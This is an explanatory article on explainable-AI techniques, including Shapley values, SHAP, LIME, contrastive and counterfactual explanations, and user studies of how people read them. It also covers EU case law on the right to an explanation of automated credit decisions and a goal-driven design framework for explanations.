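*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives an example of a model that computes the score *A* + *B* + 10*AC* + 10*BC*, where an unknown feature counts as 0. When all three features equal 1, the score is 22. *C* adds nothing if it joins first, because it only matters in combination with the others. It adds 10 if it joins second and 20 if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so *C* gets the average, 10. *A* and *B* are interchangeable in the formula, so they split the remaining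 12 equally and get 6 each.

Shapley proved that his is the only division with four properties. The shares add up to the total. Two players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, and a player who never contributes gets nothing. When two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games. These properties are attractive for an explanation, but calculating the shares exactly requires every subset of features. With 30 features there are more than a billion subsets, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the average from a random sample of joining orders.

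### SHAP and the problem of the missing feature

The formula doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be unknown, and a model that takes heart rate as an input can't run without one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines *v*(*S*) as the model's average output given the values of the features in *S*. Its method, SHAP, starts from a base value, the average output when no features are known, and divides the difference between the actual output and the base value among the features. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, which is the +0.4 in the age example.

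Lundberg and Lee also showed that several existing attribution methods produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number per feature. They proved that, within that class, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The numbers must add up to the model's output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

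In practice, the program fills in unknown features with values from other cases, in one of two ways. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when pace is high and 0 otherwise, and does not use heart rate. Pace and heart rate are both high in half the data and both low in the other half, so the base value is 0.5. For a wearer with high values for both, the output is 1. If the program fills in each feature independently of the other, pace gets +0.5 and heart rate gets 0. If it fills in only values that fit the known features, each gets +0.25, because either feature is enough to determine the other.

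The first answer describes the model better, but the program had to run the model on people with a high pace and a low heart rate to get it. No such people exist in the data, and a learned model can behave strangely on such cases. The second answer avoids these cases but gives credit to a feature that the model does not use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only when features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but often assume independence to make the calculation feasible, which amounts to using the first.

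### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had taken a different route a year earlier. Their method, LIME, fits a simple linear model that imitates the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It makes altered copies of the case by switching some of its parts off, for instance by deleting words from an email or greying out patches of a photograph. It runs the complex model *f* on each copy *z* and then looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

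$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z')\bigr]^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where *z′* lists which parts are on or off, *D* is the distance between the copy and the original case *x*, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. LIME also limits the number of terms in *g*, so that a person can read it. With 5,000 copies and a forest of 1,000 trees, this took a laptop under three seconds. An image network took about ten minutes per prediction.

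In their best example, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back for testing. LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure gave no hint of this, and a few local explanations were enough to expose it. (For a more global view, Ribeiro and colleagues also wrote a procedure that picks a small, varied set of cases to explain.)

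The weights depend on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose one fits a linear model to the exercise device around the woman's session, using copies of the session with readings within 0.5 of hers. The device classifies every copy as "Not exercising", so all the weights are zero. With readings up to 2 units away, temperature and pace get positive weights, and so does heart rate, because some copies now have a temperature above 5. Neither result is an error, but a user who sees only the weights can't tell which neighbourhood they describe.

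Random sampling adds some noise. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to it because distant copies get little weight, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Running LIME again with fresh copies is an easy way to check for it. LIME can also fail in more basic ways. If a model calls every sepia photograph "retro", greying out patches will never reveal the reason. If the model curves sharply even close to the case, no linear imitation will be accurate.

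LIME's linear model normally approximates the original model's probabilities, but it can produce numbers below 0 or above 1. Fitting log-odds instead avoids this problem, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the weights then describe changes in a quantity further removed from the final decision.

Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one weights the copies differently. For *M* features, a copy with *k* of them switched on gets the weight

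$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

With four features, Kernel SHAP, the reweighted version of LIME, gives a weight of 0.25 to a copy that keeps one or three of them and 0.125 to a copy that keeps two. LIME's weighting favours the copies most like the original, so it gives the least weight to a copy that keeps only one feature. Kernel SHAP usually needs fewer runs of the model than sampling the orders in which features join.

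With so many choices, it isn't surprising that methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct until one specifies what the attribution is relative to, and they want researchers to report those choices alongside the numbers. It would be reasonable to ask the same of product designers.

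### The same weights for "and" and "or"

Even an exact Shapley value, with every choice stated, can leave out what a user most wants to know. For example, suppose two features, *A* and *B*, both equal 1, and an unknown feature counts as 0. One model outputs 1 only if both features are 1, and another outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | A adds 0, then B adds 1 | A adds 1, then B adds 0 |
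| B joins first | B adds 0, then A adds 1 | B adds 1, then A adds 0 |
| Attributions | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Output after switching off A alone | 0 | 1 |

The explanations are identical, and the models respond differently to the same change. No amount of care in reading "0.5 and 0.5" could distinguish them, because averaging over the joining orders has removed the difference. Attributions alone therefore do not settle what would change the output. (A rule trace fares little better here. A tree for "A or B" that tests *A* first would return "A is 1", which wrongly suggests that switching off *A* would be enough.)

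*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* works through this pair and then finds the same thing in real loan data. It uses 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club to build a simulated system that refuses applicants whose estimated probability of default exceeds 23%. For one refused applicant, the loan amount and the annual income each had an attribution of 0.5, and changing either one to the average would have secured the loan. With a cut-off 2.5 percentage points lower, both attributions were still 0.5, but the applicant would have needed both changes.

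Those attributions explained the yes-or-no decision rather than the estimated probability. The model was a logistic regression, so an applicant who had its log-odds terms and the cut-off could have worked out by subtraction which changes were enough to reverse the decision. The loan example is therefore slightly weaker evidence against attributions than it looks. But the subtraction only works when the model adds up its terms, and people mostly use SHAP for models that don't.

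Explaining the score can mislead readers about the decision. In the earlier example with a score of 22, *C* had the largest attribution. But if the system acts whenever the score reaches 1, *C* is irrelevant to the decision, because *A* or *B* alone brings the score to 1 and *C* alone leaves it at 0. A feature with zero attribution can also be relevant. In a decision constructed in the paper, a third feature adds 1 in two of the six joining orders, subtracts 1 in two others and does nothing in the last two. Its average contribution is zero, but switching it off reverses the decision.

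A better baseline can give different attributions to two models that were previously confusable, but other pairs remain confusable. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat an unknown feature as equally likely to be 0 or 1, and their method gives each feature an attribution of 1/8 in "A or B" and 3/8 in "A and B", so these two models can now be told apart. But consider three features that all equal 1, with one model that outputs 1 when at least two features are on and another that outputs 1 when an odd number are on. Each feature gets 1/6 in both models, even though switching off one feature leaves the first model's output unchanged and changes the second's from 1 to 0.

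### How people read the scores

Most users do not know how the program calculated the scores, so how they read the scores matters as much as the calculation. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people read them through forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a given case. They compared three displays. One showed only the feature values, and the other two added either signed attributions or what they called importance scores, which are attributions with the negative ones set to zero. The hospital patient's importance scores would be 1.5 for oxygen, 1.2 for blood pressure, 0.4 for age and 0 for heart rate, and the display would not show which output the bars supported.

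Twenty undergraduates first thought aloud while they made their predictions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified four strategies:

- **Sensitive-features categorization:** pick a few features that seem to matter in general, ignore the rest, and recall similar cases. People did this when they had no explanation.
- **Salient-features categorization:** look at the features with the highest scores in this case, and recall cases with similar values for them.
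- **Attribution sum:** add up the evidence for each output. With importance scores, people had to supply the direction of each feature from memory.
- **Importance categorization:** look for patterns in the scores themselves and ignore the feature values.

Importance categorization is the strategy based on a misreading of the scores. One student decided that a wine was of the first type whenever vinegar taint had a higher score than alcohol. The student was treating the score as a measurement of the wine, but a high score for alcohol only means that alcohol mattered, which could be because there was a lot of it or because there was very little. Everyone who saw signed attributions added them up, while students who saw importance scores used three strategies. Some found the importance scores so confusing that they went back to ignoring them.

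The larger study had 335 online participants, after a comprehension test excluded another 165. Each person used one display and one of three models, which predicted income, forest type or wine quality from five features. In each of two sessions, they practised on 10 cases with feedback, then predicted 36 more without feedback. The explanation was visible for half of those 36. With two possible outputs, guessing would score about 50%.

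| Correct predictions | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions visible | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Importance scores visible | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Practised with attributions, now hidden | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Practised with importance scores, now hidden | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| No explanation at any point | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

Visible attributions clearly helped, but they are built to add up to the model's output, so people can read off the answer by comparing the red bars with the blue ones, without learning anything about wine or forests. The rows with hidden explanations are a better test of what people had learned about the model, and the results there are much weaker. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a lasting benefit as a general trend, but in their significance tests, only one of the six comparisons with the group that had no explanation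 supports it, the one for importance scores on wine. For forest type, people who had practised with attributions did no better than people who had never seen one.

To estimate how common each strategy was, Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted a computer model of memory and attention to each person's answers. When importance scores were visible, attribution sum fitted 37–39% of sessions, depending on the dataset, and was the most accurate strategy. Importance categorization, in which people misread the scores, fitted only 3–7%. Sensitive-features categorization, which doesn't use the scores, fitted 22–35%. It was generally the least accurate strategy, slightly worse than importance categorization, although many of these differences were not statistically reliable. About 14% of participants appeared to answer at random.

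Forward simulation cannot detect the confusion between "and" and "or". A participant who sees two bars of 0.5 pointing the same way will add them and predict the right output for both models. An experimenter can find out whether she knows what switching off *A* would do only by asking her to change the inputs. Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that their study omits this task.

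## Why not, how to and what if

A user has to compare her case with another one to find out what would change an output. Three of the eight types involve this comparison, and they differ in what she supplies. For a What If explanation, she chooses the inputs and the program shows what the model would output. For a How To explanation, she chooses an output and the program shows the conditions under which the model would return it. For a Why Not explanation, she names the output she expected (the foil), and the program shows what in her case led to the output she got (the fact).

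All three are easy to compute for the exercise device, because it is a decision tree:

| Question | Procedure | Answer for the woman on the bike |
|---|---|---|
| What if my pace were 4? | Replace the 2 with a 4 and run the tree again | "Exercising" |
| How could I get "Exercising"? | Find every path that ends in "Exercising" and list its tests | Temperature above 5 and heart rate above 1, or temperature at most 5 and pace above 3 |
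| Why not "Exercising"? | Take the same paths and keep only the tests that she failed | Her temperature was not above 5 (warm path); her pace was not above 3 (cool path) |

The How To procedure starts at each endpoint labelled "Exercising" and works back to the top of the tree, collecting the tests on the way. The Why Not procedure reuses those paths but removes every test the case passed. The woman's heart rate of 2 passed its test, so only the temperature test remains from the warm path.

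Her rule trace, "temperature at most 5 and pace at most 3", contains the same two facts as her Why Not answer. The Why answer joins them with "and" because both had to hold for the device to output "Not exercising", while the Why Not answer lists them as alternatives because reversing either one would have produced "Exercising". This correspondence does not hold for the wearer with a heart rate of 0.5, who has the same trace but failed both tests on the warm path.

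A What If question has one answer, while a How To question usually has many, because many combinations of inputs lead to the same output. A program can answer What If for any model by running the model again, but the user has to search for the inputs that produce the output she wants. Suppose she wants to find the threshold for pace, which lies between 2 and 4. She tries 4 and gets "Exercising", then 3 and gets "Not exercising", then 3.5, and so on, halving the gap each time. Ten halvings narrow the gap from 2 to about 0.002. This method assumes that the output switches only once between 2 and 4. Lim and colleagues noted in 2019 that What If had received little attention in recent AI research. It had also done poorly in the 2009 experiment on how well people understood a system.

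### Why people ask about foils

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, argues that people who ask "Why P?" want to know "Why P rather than Q?", even if they leave Q unstated. Miller had surveyed more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and considered this perhaps their most important finding. Q, called the foil, shows what the user expected and which part of the system she has misunderstood. It also shortens the answer, because the explainer can leave out whatever P and Q have in common.

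In Miller's example, an algorithm correctly labels a photograph as a crow. An attribution would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. If the user asks why it is a crow and not a magpie, most of that is useless, since she already knows that it is a bird and magpies have beaks too. She needs to know about the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan.

An explainer who picks the wrong foil can give a true answer that doesn't address the question. A journalist reportedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Software can make the same mistake when a user doesn't state her foil. If an activity recogniser outputs "sitting", she may have expected "standing" or "walking",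 and the two may call for different answers.

Philosophers have disagreed about what counts as a difference between fact and foil. David Lewis proposed citing an event in the fact's history that would not have been in the foil's history, had the foil occurred. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University, which is in Melbourne, had invited him. If Oxford had also invited him, Monash's invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would have played no part in a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne. Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, on which Miller builds, handles this case by requiring both a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding event for the foil. Oxford's invitation would be a corresponding event, so Monash's would not meet the condition.

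Dennis Temple objected that a contrastive question is just an ordinary question about a longer fact. "Why P rather than Q?" presupposes that P happened and Q did not, so in his view it simply asks "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that the two questions call for different answers. A full explanation of why one barn burned down and others don't would have to cover the oxygen, the dry hay and the missing sprinklers. Someone who asks why this barn burned, when barns usually don't, is satisfied to hear about the dropped cigarette. Lipton seems right about what people want to hear, and that matters more to a designer than whether the contrast is part of the question's logical form.

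Another objection is that some why-questions have no foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller cites, list three kinds of contrastive question and a "plain fact" question, which asks only why an object has some property. A person who is curious about how the exercise device works may not have expected any other output. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* responds that even "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be rephrased as a contrast without any apparent change in meaning. That is probably true, since one can always add "rather than not eating it". But such a broad foil rules out very few causes, and Lipton thought that explaining why a barn burned down rather than not burning down required a complete list of causes. The claim that every why-question is contrastive is therefore easiest to defend with broad foils, which do little to narrow the explanation. The weaker claim, that users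 often have a particular foil in mind and are better served by an answer that addresses it, has some direct support. Besides Lim and Dey's work, Miller cites a study by Haynes and colleagues in which users of a virtual aviation pilot particularly sought information about contrast cases.

### Two answers that tie

A program that can show only one Why Not answer might choose the path with the fewest failed tests. This rule gives no result for the woman on the bike, who failed one test on each path, so the program will probably show whichever path it found first.

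If the device reports only that her pace was too low, she may wrongly conclude that it can never recognise a session on an exercise bike, although it would do so as soon as her temperature passed 5. If it reports only that her temperature was too low, she may put on a sweater and never learn that a brisk walk would have counted. Both reasons are true, but giving only one suggests that she had to make that particular change, when either would have been enough.

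The choice also affects what she can object to. An insurer that adjusts her premium would probably rather tell her to move faster than reveal that it penalises people who stay cool while exercising. Showing both answers solves the problem here and adds only one line. But a large tree may have hundreds of endpoints with the wanted output, so somebody has to decide which ones the user sees.

### Is a Why Not answer also a How To answer?

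Lim and colleagues wrote that Why Not explanations are "essentially How To explanations", because a user who learns which inputs separated the fact from the foil also learns what to change. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) treats the two ideas as related but distinct. It defines a contrastive explanation as the reason the fact occurred and the foil did not, and a counterfactual explanation as the past events that would have brought about the foil.

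For rules, the 2019 claim is nearly right, but a Why Not answer leaves out conditions that the user already meets and may have to keep meeting. Suppose the device's Why Not answer is only that the woman's temperature was too low. She pedals until it reaches 5.5, gets off and sits down, and by the time she checks the device her heart rate has fallen to 1. It still shows "Not exercising" because the warm path also requires a heart rate above 1. The How To answer includes that condition, but the Why Not answer leaves it out because her heart rate was high enough at the time.

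A Why Not answer can also be correct but incomplete. The wearer with a heart rate of 0.5 failed the heart rate test on the warm path, which does distinguish her case from one the device would have accepted by that route. But if she raised only her heart rate, to 2, the output would stay the same. Citing one difference can satisfy someone's curiosity, but it isn't enough for instructions, which have to include every necessary change.

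Lim and colleagues make their own exception for feature attributions, which they do not consider particularly useful for How To explanations. From an attribution of −0.6 for pace, the woman would learn that her slow pace counted against "Exercising", but not that the threshold is 3. Nor would she learn whether changing pace alone would be enough, as the "and" and "or" models showed. Lim and colleagues knew of no attribution-based explanation that served users who wanted to predict and control a system. This is a large exception, since they also described attributions as very popular. Their claim is slightly too strong for models that add up their terms, like the one in the Lending Club example.

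The claim fails most clearly when the foil really happened. Miller separates "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "Why P in this case but Q in that one?", where both outputs are real. Suppose the woman went for a run yesterday with a temperature of 6, a heart rate of 3 and a pace of 5, and the device output "Exercising". She asks why it recognised yesterday's session but not today's. She was warmer yesterday, so the device followed its warm path and never tested her pace. This explains the difference between the two days, but she can't work out from a temperature of 6 where the threshold lies. Likewise, a bank might explain that it refused one applicant and accepted her neighbour because the neighbour was fifteen years older. That could be a good answer to her question, but she could use it only to complain, since she can't change her age.

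### Searching for the nearest change

A neural network has no paths to list, so a program has to search its inputs instead. It looks for a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which changes to the inputs would have produced a different output. For a case *x*₀, the usual approach is to find

$$x_C = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x_0, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{the wanted output}$$

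Here *f* is the model, *x′* is a candidate set of inputs and *d* is a measure of distance. The program looks for the case most like the user's own that gets the output she wants. Unlike the search for a counter-example, this search can make up a case that nobody has recorded.

The search can't choose between temperature and pace for the woman on the bike, because both are one unit short. (Strictly, no nearest case exists, because a pace of 3.01 is closer to hers than 3.1 and 3.001 is closer still, so programs use a small margin.) Designers usually rescale features to make their units comparable. Suppose temperature readings typically vary by 0.5 and pace readings by 2. Dividing by those amounts makes the change in temperature 2 units long and the change in pace only 0.5, so the search selects the change in pace. The explanation is then determined by the designer's choice of scale, which doesn't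 come from the model.

Which change counts as smallest also depends on the formula for distance. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of \$50,000 and \$4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to \$14,000. Suppose, to fill in the example, that the bank approves anyone whose income and balance add up to at least \$64,000. She could add \$10,000 to her balance, or \$5,000 each to her income and balance. In straight-line distance, the second option is closer, at about \$7,100. If the program adds up the changes, the options tie at \$10,000. If it counts how many features change, the first option is closer.

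Distance alone can produce a useless recommendation, so designers judge counterfactuals by several other criteria:

- **Validity:** the model really does give the wanted output for the new inputs.
- **Sparsity:** few features change, so that a person can take in the explanation.
- **Plausibility:** the new inputs resemble a case that could exist.
- **Feasibility:** the person could actually make the change.

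Anybody with access to the model can check a counterfactual's validity with a single run, but some methods do not guarantee it, as Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. One of these methods returns several counterfactuals at once, which is unfortunate because a set of different counterfactuals is the obvious remedy for ties.

People have to specify which changes are feasible, since a model contains no information about what its users can change. When Röber and colleagues generated counterfactuals for house prices, they fixed each house's postcode, energy efficiency and monument status. They also required at least one bathroom, at least 30 square metres of living area and a construction year no later than 2024. Because each of these limits applies to a single feature, they would still allow implausible combinations, such as a house of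 30 square metres with three bathrooms.

### A change to the model's inputs and a change in the world

The loan applicant will probably read the bank's suggestion as a plan. In Günther and colleagues' example, she reasons that if she raises her income to \$55,000, she can save \$5,000 a year and reapply at 34 with the extra \$10,000. She assumes that a balance above \$14,000 would be at least as good as \$14,000 exactly and that a higher income won't hurt (monotonicity, in their terms). She also assumes that the suggestion will still hold when she is two years older (stability of the counterfactual). They add that she may expect similar applicants to receive similar advice (stability around the input).

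The bank's suggestion guarantees none of this, since it concerns a single point. Günther and colleagues show a random forest in which increasing working hours changes the output and increasing them further changes it back. An applicant who sees only the counterfactual cannot tell whether the bank's model has such reversals.

They define a counterfactual *x*_C as stable if it lies inside a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, throughout which the model gives the wanted output. This standard is easy to meet because the box can be tiny, so the applicant also needs to know how large it is. Searching for the nearest counterfactual works against her, since the search stops as soon as the output changes and leaves almost no margin on the side where it changes.

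The exercise device has the same problem. Suppose it advises a wearer with a heart rate of 0.5 to raise her pace from 2 to 3.5. The advice works for any pace above 3, but only while her temperature stays at or below 5. If walking faster warms her to 5.1 and her heart rate reaches only 0.9, the device switches to the warm path and outputs "Not exercising", even though she followed its advice. Günther and colleagues cite several studies of such downstream effects among features.

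Their remedy is an explanation card that gives the limits in plain language. In one example, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice to an applicant without savings is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, any larger amount would also work as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing and other credits make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of her dependants might. Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could hurt their chances. The card also makes the model look rather arbitrary, and applicants deserve to know this even though a bank may not welcome it.

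Even a stable counterfactual describes the model, whose output can change without any change in what it is supposed to detect. The woman on the bike could get "Exercising" by holding a hot-water bottle against the sensor. The loan applicant could get approved by borrowing \$10,000 from a relative for a week, though this would make her no more able to repay the loan. The bank might also replace its model while she is saving.

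The wording of a counterfactual can hide these problems. Lim and colleagues take from Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein a distinction between counterfactual reasoning, which is about the past, and transfactual reasoning, which is about the future. The bank can verify a counterfactual such as "With \$14,000 in your account, we would have approved you" by running the model once. A transfactual such as "If you save \$14,000, we will approve you" is a forecast about the applicant, the bank and its next model.

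### Ranges instead of points

An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature instead of a single value, which allows some margin. Röber and colleagues tested whether these ranges help people. They cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods include any evaluation with users.

Their 236 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, worked with a random forest that predicted house prices from ten features, using synthetic data based on the Dutch housing market. Each participant saw either no explanation, SHAP scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The abstract calls the design within-subjects, but nobody saw more than one kind of explanation. Both kinds of counterfactual described changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. The intervals covered a tenth of each feature's range.

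| Block | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 houses | Estimate the true price after seeing the features, the AI's prediction and any explanation | Smaller errors with intervals than with no explanation |
| 20 houses | Estimate the true price and the AI's prediction from the features alone | No significant differences |
| 30 houses | Decide whether the AI or oneself should estimate the price | The interval group chose the AI more often than the group with no explanation, but only when all features were visible |

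Intervals were the only kind of explanation to beat the control group significantly, but the three kinds did not differ significantly from one another. These results don't quite support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior. In the first block, the estimated reduction in error, on a standardised scale, was 0.164 for intervals, 0.123 for points and 0.097 for SHAP scores. The result for points narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.079).

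The first block is also a doubtful measure of understanding, because the AI's prediction was on the screen and participants could reduce their error by moving their estimates towards it without learning anything about the model. The interval group was more willing to hand the task to the AI in the last block, which fits this reading. The middle block tested understanding better because it included forward simulation, and the explanations made no detectable difference there.

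Relying on the AI was generally sensible in this experiment, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether intervals would make people equally willing to follow a bad model.

### What European law requires

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what explanation a company owes someone it has scored. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet disclosed a score that indicated very good credit, but told her little more about how it was calculated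 than that certain socio-demographic data had been given "equal weighting".

The Court held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. In terms of intelligibility types, this is a Why explanation plus the part of Inputs that identifies the features. A separate provision of the same article entitles her to the values of those features, so that she can check that they are correct. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, and the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement.

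The judgment also mentions counterfactuals, though it doesn't require them. The Austrian court may find it sufficient to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. If the company chooses the variation, this is a counterfactual explanation, which answers Why Not and, with the reservations above, How To. If CK could choose it, it would answer What If, but nothing in the judgment entitles her to do so. The wording concerns a past decision, which suits the main purpose the Court gives for the right, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. A person can contest a refusal without knowing how to get accepted next time.

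A comparison of two real outputs comes closer to being obligatory. If the Austrian court establishes that the company used a different score from the one it disclosed, CK's right includes an explanation of the difference between the two results. The answer to this kind of Why Not question need not contain any advice.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had asked for much more, including the formula, CK's value for each factor, the intervals within which different data receive the same value, and scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The intervals would have shown her how much a detail could change without affecting her score. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. If a company objects that information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the competent authority or court, which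 weighs the interests case by case.

Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, doubt that this arrangement helps consumers. They read the passage on variation as endorsing counterfactual explanations and translate it as "It will be transparent enough", which is firmer than the judgment's statement that the national court "could" find it so. Their main worry applies on either reading. If only the scoring company can run the model, it can select the counterfactual that makes its decision look best, and a consumer cannot discover what it left out. A company whose score depends on both address and credit cards could truthfully tell an applicant that one card fewer would have been enough, without mentioning that a different address would also have been enough. Langenbucher and Bauer want a neutral body with access to the model to produce the explanations instead.

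## Building explanations to fit the user's reasoning

A neutral body that explained credit scores would still have to choose which explanation to give, as every designer does. The methods don't settle that choice, since a program can compute SHAP values for a model whether or not its users need them. In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) complained that developers gave little justification for their choices. They wanted designers to stop picking explanations because a technique was popular or a type appeared in a taxonomy. One taxonomy they cited was Lim and Dey's list, though Lim was also a co-author of the 2019 paper. Their framework of "reasoned explanations" starts with how the user has to reason and looks for an explanation that supports that reasoning.

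### From goals to techniques

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want explanations for a purpose, such as finding out what caused a surprising output.
2. They pursue each purpose through particular forms of reasoning.
3. Each form of reasoning needs particular information.
4. XAI techniques differ in the information they supply.
5. A designer should therefore start from the purpose and work towards the technique.

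Few people would deny that different techniques supply different information, but the claims about reasoning are more open to dispute. Wang and colleagues base them on a review of philosophy, psychology and research on medical decisions, which they did not intend to be complete. They looked for connections between theories of reasoning and existing techniques, then for gaps, then for more theories. The resulting links are plausible proposals rather than experimental findings.

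The framework includes four basic forms of reasoning, and the woman on the exercise bike could use any of them:

- **Deduction** goes from premises to what follows from them. If she knows the device's rules and her own readings, she can work out that the output must be "Not exercising".
- **Induction** goes from observed cases to a generalization. The device has missed her last ten bike sessions, so she concludes that it usually misses them.
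- **Abduction** goes from an observation to its likeliest explanation. She did this when she guessed from her low pace that the device measures movement over the ground.
- **Analogy** goes from one case to another. The device recognised a friend's rowing session once the friend got hot, so it might do the same for a bike session.

People often combine these. In the hypothetico-deductive model, which Wang and colleagues take from the philosopher Karl Popper, a person notices a problem, forms a hypothesis, deduces what else would be true if it were right, and looks for observations that would refute it. Suppose the woman suspects that the device considers only pace, and deduces that a sweater should make no difference. She puts one on and pedals until her temperature passes 5, the device switches to "Exercising", and she drops the hypothesis. An Inputs explanation could have suggested the hypothesis,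 because it shows the low pace, but it could not have tested it. For the test, she could have used a What If explanation instead of the sweater, though that would not have suggested the hypothesis in the first place.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that goals matter. In *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo asked 412 people to rate explanations of invented organisms and objects on a scale from 1 to 9. One organism, the glenta, rises to the ocean's surface by day. A mechanistic explanation was that it has light-seeking photoreceptors, and a functional one was that it takes in oxygen at the surface. Participants knew what kind of prediction they would have to make after each rating.

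| Average rating | Expecting to predict from causes | Expecting to predict from functions |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic explanation | 7.44 | 6.64 |
| Functional explanation | 6.57 | 7.49 |

People preferred the explanation that suited their task. The pattern is less neat than it looks in the table, because mechanistic explanations scored 7.46 among people who expected to predict from categories, even though they had no obvious advantage for that task. The effect was also small. Poor, circular explanations scored about 2 whatever the goal. A second experiment, in which 496 people played a museum assistant, gave similar results for mechanistic and functional explanations. But these were ratings of explanations about organisms and objects, and people who like an explanation more don't necessarily reason better with it.

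### What explanations are made of

Wang and colleagues also break explanations down into elements, so that a designer can check what information an explanation contains.

| Element | What it is | Example from the exercise device |
|---|---|---|
| Name | What a feature or output is called | "Pace" |
| Value | What the model received or returned | 2 |
| Attribution | How far a feature pushed the output, and in which direction | −0.6 for pace |
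| Clause | A condition that compares a value with a threshold | "Pace is above 3" |
| Instance | A whole case | Yesterday's run, with a temperature of 6, a heart rate of 3 and a pace of 5 |

Designers combine these elements into a few standard structures. A list of names and values is an Inputs explanation, while SHAP and LIME usually provide a list of names and attributions. Clauses combine into rules or branch into a decision tree. A graph, with concepts as points and relationships as lines, can represent more complicated information, such as which diseases produce which symptoms.

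This breakdown shows when explanations differ only in appearance. Suppose a program explains why it classified a film review as negative by colouring the words, with darker shades for stronger influence. A bar chart with one bar per word looks different but contains the same names and attributions, so offering both gives users a choice of format but no new information. Users can also mistake different explanations for the same one, because a bar chart of values looks just like a bar chart of attributions. The student who treated the score for vinegar taint as a measurement of the wine had mistaken an attribution for a value.

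Rules and trees are a closer case. Lim and colleagues treat them as equivalent because logic can convert one into the other. The device's tree has three tests. Written as rules, it has four paths with two clauses each, or eight clauses. The difference grows quickly with depth. A full tree with five levels has 31 tests, but its rules have 160 clauses. The tree is probably easier to use for following one case, and the rules for finding every way to get "Exercising". Although the content is the same, a designer still has to find out which version people can use.

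The elements also leave out how the clauses fit together. "Temperature above 5 and pace above 3" has the same clauses as "temperature above 5 or pace above 3", and it describes a different model. Lim and Dey's toolkit, which generated Laksa's answers, kept this information by storing a rule-based explanation as a set of alternatives, each of which is a conjunction of conditions. For the output "Exercising", the device has two:

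$$(\text{temperature} > 5 \;\land\; \text{heart rate} > 1) \;\lor\; (\text{temperature} \le 5 \;\land\; \text{pace} > 3)$$

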